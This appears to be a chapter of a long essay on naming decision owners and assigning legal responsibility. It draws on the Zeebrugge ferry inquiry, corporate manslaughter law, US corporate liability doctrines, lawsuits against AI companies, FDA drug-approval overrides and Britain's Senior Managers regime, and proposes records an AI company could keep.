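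Managers ashore had rejected a cheap remedy. In 1983 a sister ship had left port with its doors open because its assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Two years later, one of that ship's captains suggested a warning light on the bridge. The managers replied sarcastically, and one asked whether captains also needed a light to show that the man who closed the doors was awake and sober. After the disaster, the company fitted lights to the Herald's sister ships within days.

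Justice Barry Sheen, who led the inquiry, found serious fault in Stanley, Sabel and Lewry. He also wrote that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. He found that the directors had not properly understood their duties and that everyone involved in management shared responsibility.

| | Warning lights, 1985 | Departure from Zeebrugge, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed | A captain of the sister ship | Nobody; it was a routine sailing |
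| Who advised | Managers ashore | Nobody reported on the doors |
| Who could refuse | Managers ashore | Lewry |
| Who signed | Nobody approved the lights | Nobody; Lewry relied on silence |
| What was recorded | The suggestion and the managers' replies | The standing orders, but no report that the doors were shut |
| Who bore consequences | No manager was convicted | Sheen suspended Lewry's certificate for one year and Sabel's for two |

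### Why the manslaughter case failed

In 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals, from Stanley up to directors, with manslaughter. The company argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter. Justice Turner disagreed, so a jury could in principle convict an English company of the crime.

Under the *identification principle*, the prosecution could convict a company of manslaughter only by proving that a particular person senior enough to embody it, its "controlling mind", was personally guilty. That person had to have ignored an obvious and serious risk that the ship would sail with its doors open, or seen the risk and taken it anyway.

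The evidence did not establish this. Several of the company's own captains testified that the risk had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described extra precautions on their ships but did not say that the Herald's system was obviously dangerous. In October 1990 Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, and the prosecution dropped its case against Stanley and Sabel.

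Turner also refused to add up the faults of several people to make the company guilty. The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, explains that under this rule the company was not guilty if several directors each held a few "jigsaw pieces" of an obvious risk. But adding up the faults might not have saved this prosecution, because hardly anyone had thought the risk obvious.

The rule has a respectable purpose, since manslaughter is a grave crime and it seems unfair to combine several innocent minds into a guilty one. But it also gave companies a reason to organise themselves badly, because a company with a decision owner for safety would have been easier to convict than one without. The Herald Families Association, which represented relatives of the victims, complained that a board could build an "impenetrable defence" by making none of its members responsible for safety.

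The law also favoured large companies. In 1994 OLL Ltd became the first English company convicted of manslaughter. It was a small business that ran an activity centre and had sent teenagers on a fatal canoe trip. Its managing director, Peter Kite, was so plainly in charge that his conviction established the company's guilt. In 2000 the Court of Appeal confirmed that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter unless an identified person was proved guilty, according to a summary of *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (LCCSA, 2000).

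### One rule for comparing the tests

Suppose an AI company adopts a rule that lets its assistant calculate doses of a children's medicine. A lawyer knows that the manufacturer has started selling a version five times as strong, but assumes the assistant asks parents which version they have. An engineer knows that the assistant calculates every dose for the old version, but has never heard of the new one. Both approve the rule, as does the vice president who runs the approval process and knows neither fact. A parent gives the dose the assistant calculated, using the stronger version, and the child dies.

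Under the old English rule, the company would almost certainly escape conviction for manslaughter. Two of its employees together knew enough to prevent the death, but neither alone knew enough to see the danger. Unless a senior person's own carelessness was gross, the court would have no guilty person to identify with the company.

### Judging how the company is run

Parliament replaced that rule with the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. An organisation is now guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and falls far below what one could reasonably expect. Senior management's failings must be a substantial part of that shortfall. *Corporate Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, explains that prosecutors can add together the failings of several people, and that the senior managers' failings need not be gross by themselves.

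In the medicine case, a jury could consider why lawyers and engineers approved a rule about children's doses without comparing what they knew. If senior managers had set up a process in which departments signed off separately and nobody tested the resulting rule, the company might well be guilty. If they had required a joint test and a junior employee had skipped it, the company would have a much better defence. This resembles Thompson's idea of design responsibility, except that the organisation is responsible.

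One objection is that the offence does not punish the people at fault. Prosecutors cannot charge an individual with it, even for helping to commit it. The convicted company pays a fine, normally between £180,000 and £20 million according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Shareholders or customers who had no say in the approval may bear the cost. Prosecutors can still charge a manager with manslaughter under the older law, but they must prove that manager's own gross negligence.

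The Act also applies only if someone has died. If the child had survived with brain damage, prosecutors could not have used it, however badly the company had organised its approvals.

Executives who try to protect the company by leaving safety to junior staff could still make it liable, despite the requirement about senior management, because leaving dangerous decisions to people without the knowledge or authority to make them is itself a way of organising a company. Prosecutors would still have to show that senior managers were substantially at fault in arranging it that way.

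### Making a senior manager's crime the company's crime

Britain has since made it easier to convict companies of other crimes. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, a company commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. *The new senior manager test* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that prosecutors had found it harder to identify the "directing mind and will" of a large company than of a small one. Chambers and Partners' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that the section replaces 2023 provisions that applied a similar test to economic crimes.

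The change widens the group of people whose guilt counts as the company's, but someone must still be guilty. It would therefore make no difference in the medicine case, where nobody knowingly did anything wrong. Suppose instead that the head of the legal department knew both facts and told a pharmacy chain that the doses were safe in order to win its business. That could be fraud, and the company would be guilty of it too.

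Companies object that good procedures do not protect them. Another law firm, Burness Paull, points out in *UK corporate criminal liability extended* that section 250 offers no defence for companies with reasonable procedures, and that a company can be guilty without knowing about the crime or gaining from it. A company that had required independent tests and written objections could still be convicted because one manager lied, though its precautions might persuade prosecutors not to bring the case or a judge to impose a smaller fine.

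### Adding together what employees know

American federal law has long held companies guilty of crimes that their employees, including junior ones, commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule is hard to apply when a crime requires knowledge and no single employee knew enough.

A bank in Boston faced this problem in the 1980s. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than that amount. The bank did not report these withdrawals until it received a subpoena. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (First Circuit, 1987), the appeal court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts, although McDonough and two former head tellers had been acquitted.

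The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew that the law required a report, the bank knew both. The appeal court accepted this because companies divide their work and knowledge among many people. Without such a rule, a bank could avoid guilt by keeping its tellers ignorant of the law. The court also saw evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations, so the conviction did not rest only on the employees' combined knowledge.

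This doctrine, called *collective knowledge*, fits the medicine case. If a law made it a crime to knowingly supply dangerous dosing instructions, prosecutors could argue that the company knew about both the stronger medicine and the model's mistake. The company would then have a reason to make its departments share information, since one department's ignorance would no longer help its defence.

Other courts have resisted the idea. In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 2010), a civil case about false claims, the government accused a contractor of concealing conflicts of interest. The court rejected a jury instruction that would have let the government prove guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010). The court thought the relevant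 law required proof that an employee knew of the falsehood or recklessly ignored it. The ruling overturned a verdict of $6.49 million, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011).

The objection is convincing when the company is accused of dishonesty, because neither the lawyer nor the engineer deceived anyone, and combining what they knew does not amount to dishonesty. It is weaker when the company is accused of failing to put two obvious facts together. But prosecutors could then allege that failure directly, as they can under Britain's 2007 Act, instead of pretending that somebody knew.

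A third American court, the Fourth Circuit, has taken a middle position. Venable, also a law firm, describes a case in which the court held a contractor liable because at least one employee knew the facts that made a certificate false, even though the person who submitted it did not. Under that approach, an AI company could not escape liability by having an executive who didn't know the facts sign a safety statement. But someone would still have to know enough of the facts, and in the medicine case nobody did.

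### Punishing the person in charge

The *responsible corporate officer doctrine* does the opposite and makes an individual guilty because of their position. Its leading case, United States v. Park (1975), concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses in Baltimore and wrote to Park. When they returned a few months later, conditions had improved, but they still found contaminated food. Park said he had delegated the matter to staff he trusted.

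A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It was enough for prosecutors to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended to break the law or took part personally in storing the food. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence. Park had also been warned earlier about a warehouse in Philadelphia, which made his reliance on the same system of delegation look worse.

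American courts have applied this doctrine mainly to laws that protect public health, especially those on food and drugs, so it does not give prosecutors a general power to punish whoever runs an AI company's approval process. If it covered chatbots, the vice president who approved the medicine rule could be guilty without knowing either fact, because they could have required a joint test. Executives would then gain nothing by avoiding bad news.

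The main objection is that it can punish someone who is not morally at fault. This is easy to overlook when the penalty is a $250 fine, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, two executives of a company whose eggs had made people ill with salmonella. They had pleaded guilty, and the government had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. Such a sentence is defensible if the executives neglected clear signs of trouble. A sentence based on rank alone would be much harder to justify, and it might discourage conscientious people from becoming decision owners. British regulators of bank managers address this worry by considering whether a manager took reasonable steps.

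### The people sued over chatbots

Most legal action over chatbots is civil, so claimants seek compensation or court orders rather than criminal punishment. They often sue executives as well as the company.

In the best-known case against Character.AI, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to continue. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Conway let Garcia look for evidence on that point. Garcia agreed to settle with all the defendants in January 2026, so no court decided whether the founders were personally liable.

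In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine sued Sam Altman along with the company. They allege that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. They also sued ten unnamed employees, who allegedly took part in decisions to cut short the company's safety testing, and ten unnamed investors. California lets people sue unknown defendants under invented names and substitute the real names when they discover them, so the parents might be able to use an approval record to identify the employees.

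Altman is a defendant in other private suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) links to one whose title lists him beside three OpenAI entities. It also reports that lawyers from Tech Justice Law filed four more cases in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, after about a dozen earlier ones. The coordinated California cases have not yet established whether Altman is personally liable for any of the alleged harms.

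A ruling about Meta's social networks shows how hard it can be to hold a chief executive personally liable. In November 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, dismissed claims against Mark Zuckerberg himself in suits over harm to children. She found that controlling the company was not enough to make him liable, and that the families had not shown specifically enough what he had done. The allegation that Altman overruled safety staff is the kind of detail those suits lacked, but the Raines still have to prove it.

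This requirement is fair to executives, since a chief executive cannot take part in every decision, but it also creates an incentive to avoid leaving evidence of taking part. A decision owner who writes down their reasons leaves such evidence, whereas an executive who conveys their wishes through subordinates, as in the reported "Mark decision" on parental controls at Meta, leaves much less. However, a careful record can also protect a decision owner by showing that they consulted the right people and had good reasons.

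State attorneys general have mostly targeted OpenAI itself. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that these states accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful, and argue that internal warnings should have alerted it to the dangers. The company says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

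California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Texas sued OpenAI and also Altman personally. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a case about consumer protection, harmful advice and a chatbot addictive to children. Such a claim could make Altman answer for what OpenAI told the public without establishing who approved a particular behaviour rule.

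### Who pays and who decided wrongly

A court can decide who has to pay without examining the approval, as in New Mexico's case against Meta. Even when a court holds an executive liable, the company or its insurer may pay, so the person who made the decision may lose little money.

A company's criminal conviction can also leave the managers at fault unnamed. Under the 2007 Act, a British court can order a convicted company to correct its policies and to publicise the conviction, details of the offence, the fine and the required corrections. The Act does not require the company to name the managers whose failings contributed to the death.

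An acquittal does not show that everyone behaved well. Turner's ruling left Sheen's findings about the ferry company's managers intact, because Turner had to decide whether the evidence could prove a particular crime against a particular person, and Sheen could criticise the managers for poor management without such proof.

Civil suits can still help identify decision-makers, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial. But a settlement can end this process before the evidence becomes public. The families may reasonably prefer compensation and an end to the dispute, and their lawyers have to act for them even when the public would learn more from a trial.

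## American drug approval: an official who overrules reviewers in writing

Families who sue AI companies may wait years to learn who approved a chatbot's rules. By contrast, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, it must publish its internal reviews, including disagreements among its staff. In September 2016, these documents showed that Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, had approved a drug for a muscle disease although the scientists who assessed its effectiveness wanted to refuse it.

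### Who advises, who signs and who hears appeals

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA its trial results. Doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists at the agency write and sign reviews. The FDA can also ask a committee of outsiders to vote at a public meeting, but the agency doesn't have to follow the vote. An official with *signing authority*, the power to approve or refuse a drug on the agency's behalf, then makes the decision and explains it in a memo.

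For neurology drugs, this official was normally Ellis Unger, who ran the Office of Drug Evaluation I. Unger reported to John Jenkins, the head of the Office of New Drugs, who reported to Woodcock. In this case Woodcock made the decision herself, so she was the decision owner instead of Unger.

FDA staff can appeal a superior's scientific decision, ultimately to the commissioner, who runs the agency. A standing board first checks whether the objector got a proper hearing and whether the decision-maker considered all the evidence, but it does not rule on the science (Borio 2016, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*). Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, chaired the board.

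### Three parts in a thousand

Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen, sold as Exondys 51, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this genetic disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and thirties. Eteplirsen makes cells skip one section of the dystrophin gene's instructions so that they can read the rest and produce a shortened form of the protein. About 13 per cent of patients have a mutation for which this could work.

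The main trial had 12 patients. For 24 weeks, eight received one of two doses of the drug and four received a placebo. Then everyone got the drug. The treated boys did no better on the main test, the distance they could walk in six minutes. After about three and a half years, Unger could not distinguish the group's decline from that of untreated boys elsewhere.

That left *accelerated approval*, which lets the FDA rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company must run further trials to confirm it. Everyone at the FDA accepted dystrophin as a surrogate, but they disagreed about how much was enough.

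A 2013 article reported that eteplirsen raised the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin to 23 per cent of normal. When three pathologists reread the images without knowing who had received the drug, they found a smaller effect. A second trial provided more reliable samples. In 12 patients treated for 48 weeks, dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22 to 0.32 per cent of the normal level, depending on how Sarepta counted amounts too small to measure. Only one patient gained more than 1 per cent.

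This increase was statistically significant, meaning chance alone was unlikely to have produced it. But a real increase can still be too small to help anyone. Unger compared it to removing a thirty-second of an inch of snow from a pavement covered in ten inches.

The advisory committee met in April 2016, before the FDA had these last figures. It voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, and three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and two patient representatives. It also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked.

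### Woodcock's reasons and Unger's objections

In her signed memo of 14 July, Woodcock called the reviewers' work exemplary but disagreed with their conclusion. Many experts assumed that patients needed about 10 per cent of normal dystrophin to benefit. Woodcock thought this threshold came from a staining method that gave readings about ten percentage points higher than the newer technique. She cited boys with a different mutation who kept walking about two years longer than others, possibly because their muscles made traces of dystrophin. Even another six months of walking would matter to a patient.

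She had argued more broadly to the advisory committee that reviewers work hard to avoid approving a drug that does not work, but patients with a fatal disease suffer when the FDA makes the opposite mistake and rejects a drug that works. Some accelerated approvals would turn out to be wrong, she said, because otherwise the standard for them would be no different from the ordinary one.

Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, appealed four days after she signed. He argued that Sarepta's dystrophin figures could not be compared with published ones because laboratories measure such tiny amounts too differently. Sarepta's interim chief executive had told the committee the same thing. This objection also weakens the 10 per cent threshold, but the law requires evidence that a benefit is likely, so the uncertainty counts against approval. On the published evidence, Unger had the stronger argument.

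Unger also expected harm, including infections from the tubes through which many boys received their weekly infusions, and false hope for their families. The dose was probably also too low. In monkeys' thigh muscles, the average rate of exon skipping rose only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent between doses of 5 and 40 milligrams per kilogram, but reached 8.2 per cent at 320. Patients had received 30 or 50. Unger proposed comparing higher doses in the second trial, which was still running, and meanwhile letting other patients have eteplirsen at cost. This would have partly addressed Woodcock's concern about patients who could not wait.

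### An appeal that did not settle the science

Borio's board found that Unger had ample opportunity to make his case, and Unger agreed. But the board was troubled by how early Woodcock had taken sides. On 4 May she told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even drafts of their final reviews. When she circulated a draft of her own memo in July, almost nobody challenged her reasoning. One reviewer who knew the dystrophin research well told the board anonymously that they saw no point in commenting on her reading of it, because Woodcock had already decided.

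The board also noticed that only Woodcock had reviewed Unger's scientific objections, and that she had ruled in her own favour. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science thoroughly or appoint a panel of experts to do so. Borio added that, in her personal opinion, the data did not justify approval.

Califf deferred to Woodcock. In his ruling, quoted by BioPharma Dive, he said it would be appropriate to overrule her only if the available data could not support her decision, and that this was a matter of "reasoned expert opinion and judgment". He was troubled that she had told the board Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that it needed investors' money, but after asking her about it he concluded that she had decided on the science and had not given in to pressure.

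Califf later gave a further reason for deferring to Woodcock. He thought a political appointee should not be "delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). That is a sensible safeguard against political interference. But the board had no power to rule on the science and Califf would not substitute his judgement for Woodcock's, so no independent expert ever decided whether three parts in a thousand were enough. Califf could have appointed the panel without judging the drug himself.

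### What an outsider can establish

| | Eteplirsen, 2016 | Elevidys, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed | Sarepta | Sarepta |
| Who advised | FDA reviewers and an outside committee | FDA reviewers, and in 2023 an outside committee |
| Who could refuse | Normally Unger; in this case Woodcock, whom Califf could overrule | Peter Marks, head of the centre for gene therapies |
| Who signed | Woodcock | Marks |
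| What was recorded | Reviews, votes, Woodcock's reasons, Unger's appeal and Califf's ruling | Reviews and Marks's reasons |
| Who bore consequences | No known penalty for Woodcock; at least two reviewers left or were leaving | Two patients died; no known penalty for Marks over these decisions |

Anyone can learn from the eteplirsen file that Unger and Woodcock agreed about the measurements but disagreed about what they implied. Woodcock also wrote down the risk she was accepting, which included greater uncertainty about whether the drug worked. OpenAI, by contrast, has never said who weighed its testers' doubts before it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

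The file also shows a mistake in Woodcock's memo. She wrote in it that she had read Unger's review, but Borio pointed out that Unger finished the review two days after she signed the memo. Woodcock replied that she already knew his views.

The file is less useful for judging motives. It shows that Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval and that some letters from the public were abusive. Woodcock also had the reviewers join her at six to twelve meetings with patient groups, which one reviewer called "intimidating". She told the board that she had favoured approval since 2014 and had long thought her staff too cautious. An outsider cannot tell how much the pressure or her earlier opinion influenced her.

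### Elevidys and the deaths that followed

Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, is a gene therapy that makes muscles produce a miniature form of dystrophin. Peter Marks overruled his staff on it twice. In June 2023 he granted accelerated approval for children aged 4 and 5 who could walk, which the outside committee had narrowly supported. In his *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks listed the staff reviews he had read. BioPharma Dive reported that he interpreted the evidence of effectiveness differently from the reviewers.

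A larger trial then missed its main goal. In June 2024 Marks nonetheless gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. According to the FDA memo explaining the decision, the new data verified the benefit. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes the clinical review, which records that Marks was approving the application "by overriding" the staff. The group's *Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) calls both approvals ill-advised and recommends changing how the FDA resolves such disputes.

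In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. That July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping it. Sarepta first refused, then agreed. Shipments soon resumed for patients who could walk. In November the FDA limited the approval to those patients and required its strongest type of warning for the risk of liver damage.

Anyone can trace the use of Elevidys in patients who could not walk to Marks's decision of June 2024. It is harder to say how much he is to blame for the deaths. The reviewers had mainly disputed whether the therapy worked, so he was not ignoring a prediction that these patients would die. But only a likely benefit can justify a risk of fatal liver failure, and the reviewers doubted that benefit.

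Elevidys remains on the market, but Fidler reported in July 2026 that its sales were declining and that Sarepta had lost most of its market value in two years (*Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*). Unger had predicted that eteplirsen would probably stay on the market whether or not anyone confirmed that it worked, and it was still on sale in 2025.

That November, Sarepta announced that a trial of two similar drugs had missed its main goal. Woodcock had written in 2016 that a trial of a related drug could help show whether dystrophin predicts a benefit. By her own standard, this result counts against her reasoning, although it does not prove that eteplirsen is useless. Because she gave her reasons in writing, people could check them against evidence from nine years later.

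### What a signature does not guarantee

Neither official is known to have suffered for these decisions. Woodcock later became the FDA's acting commissioner. Marks left in 2025 after a dispute with the health secretary about vaccines. The lack of penalties may be reasonable, because penalising officials for every approval that turns out badly would make them refuse too many drugs. But nobody with power over either official appears to have later judged whether the reasoning was good enough. Some of the dissenters left sooner. Lincoln Daily News reported that Ronald Farkas, the lead reviewer of eteplirsen, had quit by the time the FDA approved it.

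An override also carries a risk for later cases. CQ Roll Call quotes an email in which Unger warned Califf that accelerated approval for rare diseases might come to depend on the centre director's opinion alone. By June 2024, Sarepta had persuaded a top FDA official to overrule staff for the third time, according to KFF Health News' *Despite Staff Opposition, FDA Official OKs Sarepta’s Duchenne Gene Therapy*. A company can learn from these decisions that a refusal by the reviewers need not be final, although the three decisions came from two officials in different centres and do not prove that one caused the next.

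The FDA does not always keep such good records. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) reports that Høeg, a former acting head of the drug centre, repeatedly overruled career scientists to block approval of a diabetes drug and did not document the evidence for her decisions. The public knows this because her successor, Michael Davis, wrote a memo about it.

A priority drug review scheme that Marty Makary introduced as commissioner has drawn similar complaints. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, relayed a report that agency leaders had voted on the first product without the review team. In February, Auchincloss (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Makary had not answered two letters about the scheme. Makary has since left, and the law firm Skadden expects his successor to rely more on career scientists (*FDA Leadership Upheaval*,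 2026). A practice of giving written reasons is easily lost if leaders can drop it unchecked.

### What an AI company would have to record

An AI company could keep a similar file for a behaviour rule or a launch.

| In the eteplirsen file | What an AI company would have to record |
|---|---|
| Specialists' signed reviews | Each adviser's name, what they checked and whether they would approve |
| Trial results, including failures | All test results for that version of the rule and the model, including bad ones |
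| The committee's questions and votes | What outside experts saw, what the company asked them and how each answered |
| Woodcock's memo | The decision owner's name, the objections they rejected and their reasons |
| Unger's appeal and Califf's ruling | Who heard the appeal, whether they examined the substance and what they decided |
| The duty to run further trials | What the company will measure after launch, by when, and which result would make it withdraw the rule |

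The first row would have changed the sleeping-pill case described at the start, in which the safety reviewer had read reports of seizures and signed anyway. If the reviewer had been required to state on a form what evidence they had found, they would have had to disclose the reports or lie about them.

The company should also avoid the FDA's problems. Advisers should finish their reviews before the decision owner announces a preference, because an early announcement makes their advice less useful. Whoever hears an appeal needs the power to judge the substance of the decision, with help from experts who have not yet taken a side.

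A full file for every change would be excessive. Unger's review alone was 42 pages long, and an AI company may revise its model every few weeks. The company could require a short memo whenever an adviser objects, and reserve the full file for major launches and for rules on subjects such as suicide or children.

An AI company's file would deserve less trust than the FDA's, even if it recorded decisions in exactly the same way. Sarepta wanted to sell eteplirsen, and the FDA, a separate public body, decided whether it could. At an AI company, the proposer, the advisers and the decision owner all work for the same employer, which profits from the launch. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the file if a regulator or independent auditor could read it and question the people who signed it.

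Candour would also carry more legal risk for an AI company. Patients generally cannot sue an FDA official personally for approving a drug, so Woodcock could admit the weaknesses in the data without giving them grounds to sue her. An AI executive who wrote an equally frank memo might later have to defend it in court, and the company's lawyers would probably advise against writing it.

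## Britain's rule that every bank risk has a named manager

Since 2016, every British bank has had to tell regulators in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of its business, whereas an FDA official becomes answerable for a drug by signing the memo that approves it. Committees still make many of the banks' decisions, but the responsible manager has to explain what they personally did about the risk.

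### The Murder on the Orient Express defence

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 forced the British government to rescue several banks. The cash it paid out peaked at £133 billion, or more than £2,000 per person. Few senior bankers suffered any penalty. In 2012 Parliament asked a commission of members from both Houses to examine standards in banking.

*Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, describes two excuses senior bankers gave. The main one was ignorance, which the commission thought was sometimes deliberate. Executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". Those who could not claim ignorance said that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual was to blame. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha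 Christie novel in which a group of passengers stabs the victim and all of them share responsibility for the killing.

Regulators already approved people for senior banking jobs before the crisis. But the commission found that approval did not give anyone a meaningful responsibility, so after each failure the regulators had to work out who had been in charge of what, and they rarely got past the claim that responsibility was collective.

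The commission also criticised a popular system called the *three lines of defence*, in which the staff who run a business manage its risks, a risk department checks them, and internal auditors check both. The commission said that this had blurred responsibilities, that risk staff and auditors lacked the status to challenge the people running the business, and that much of the system had become box-ticking. A company whose legal, safety and policy departments all review a chatbot's rules could have the same problems.

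### How the regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began on 7 March 2016 for banks, building societies and credit unions. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* page records the regime's extension to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later.

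A bank must get the regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a senior management job. It sends them a *statement of responsibilities*, which lists what that person is in charge of. It also keeps a *responsibilities map* of the whole firm, which must leave no gaps between managers' areas. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can look up whose area it happened in and ask that manager for an explanation.

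HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) explains that managers have a duty to take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably take to prevent a breach, so a manager is not automatically guilty when one occurs. Suppose a bank's lending committee approves a mortgage that misleads customers. The head of mortgages would probably have met that duty if they had delegated the checks to someone competent, read the results and acted on the one warning that came up. A head of mortgages who never asked who was doing the checks would probably have failed in that duty, even if all eight committee members had voted in favour.

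Under the old system, about 35,000 people at banks and large investment firms held the same approved status, so approval did little to show who was in charge. The new regime concentrates on a small group of senior managers, which the Treasury expected to include only about 3,100 of those people. Most of the others became *certified* staff, whose employers must confirm each year that they are fit for their jobs.

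### Who has to prove it

The commission wanted a tougher rule. If a bank broke the law, the responsible manager would have had to show that they had taken all reasonable steps, or face a possible penalty. Parliament passed a version of this *reversed burden of proof* in 2013. In October 2015, less than five months before the change was due to take effect, the government announced that it would drop the reversal and require regulators to prove that the manager had failed to take reasonable steps.

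The Treasury explained that it had decided to extend the regime from fewer than 1,000 banks, building societies and credit unions to almost 60,000 other firms, most of them much smaller and simpler than banks. It considered a reversed burden of proof disproportionate for those firms and for credit unions that rely on volunteers. It also wanted one rule for the whole industry. George Osborne, then the finance minister, said that reversing the burden for banks alone would have created "a bit of a dog's breakfast", according to Central Banking's *UK's Osborne defends 'middle way' struck by BoE bill*.

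These are good reasons to spare a small credit union, but they do not explain why a large bank needed the same relief. The regulators already applied lighter requirements to the smallest lenders, so they could have treated large banks differently here too. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Monday 26th October 2015* (2015), Lord Eatwell called the change a "spineless surrender to industry lobbying". He quoted the Treasury's assessment that the reversed burden had made banks spend more than expected on documenting who was responsible for what. Eatwell replied that Parliament had wanted this documentation.

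The burden of proof matters most when records are missing, as they were for the General Motors meeting that closed the 2005 investigation. Missing notes ordinarily hurt the regulator, which has to prove its case, but under a reversed burden they would hurt the manager, who would need them as a defence. However, a reversed burden could also end the career of a careful manager who dealt with a problem in conversation and never wrote it down.

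### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, made an offer for TSB the next year, expecting to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own system. Carlos Abarca ran SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that would build and operate the new system. In October 2015 he became TSB's chief information officer, so he had to supervise the company he had just run.

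According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) on Abarca, TSB's documents made him responsible for designing and managing the migration and for looking after the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make its services unstable and harm customers.

Many other people were monitoring the project. One committee of executives approved the plans, another, which Abarca chaired, carried them out, and the board oversaw both. TSB used the three lines of defence, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. Before the launch, the head of each department had to attest in writing that the department was ready. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. They were included in the 972-page memo recommending the launch, which the board received on 18 April 2018,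 two days before the migration began.

The extra paragraph left out several problems. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no contract with them for this work. In October 2017 a report warned the board that TSB still did not understand the risks these suppliers posed. The few services already moved, such as mobile banking and cash machines, had suffered failures, but TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest.

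On 5 April SABIS told Abarca in a letter that a few tests were unfinished but that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. Three of its four most critical suppliers had confirmed that they were ready, and the fourth did so five days later. All but one of these confirmations mentioned tasks or tests still outstanding. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. He told the board that SABIS was prepared, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The letter was in an electronic archive but not in the board's papers, so the directors relied on Abarca's account, which presented a partly hopeful letter as a firm confirmation.

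TSB moved its customers' data successfully that weekend, but many customers then could not use online, mobile or telephone banking. The bank had no practical way to return to Lloyds's system. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to fix them. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The two regulators together fined the bank £48.65 million, according to a Prudential Regulation Authority news release.

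In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca as well. It set the penalty at 15 per cent of his £777,357 pay for the year before the failure, or about £116,600, then took off 30 per cent because he had agreed to settle, which left £81,620. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

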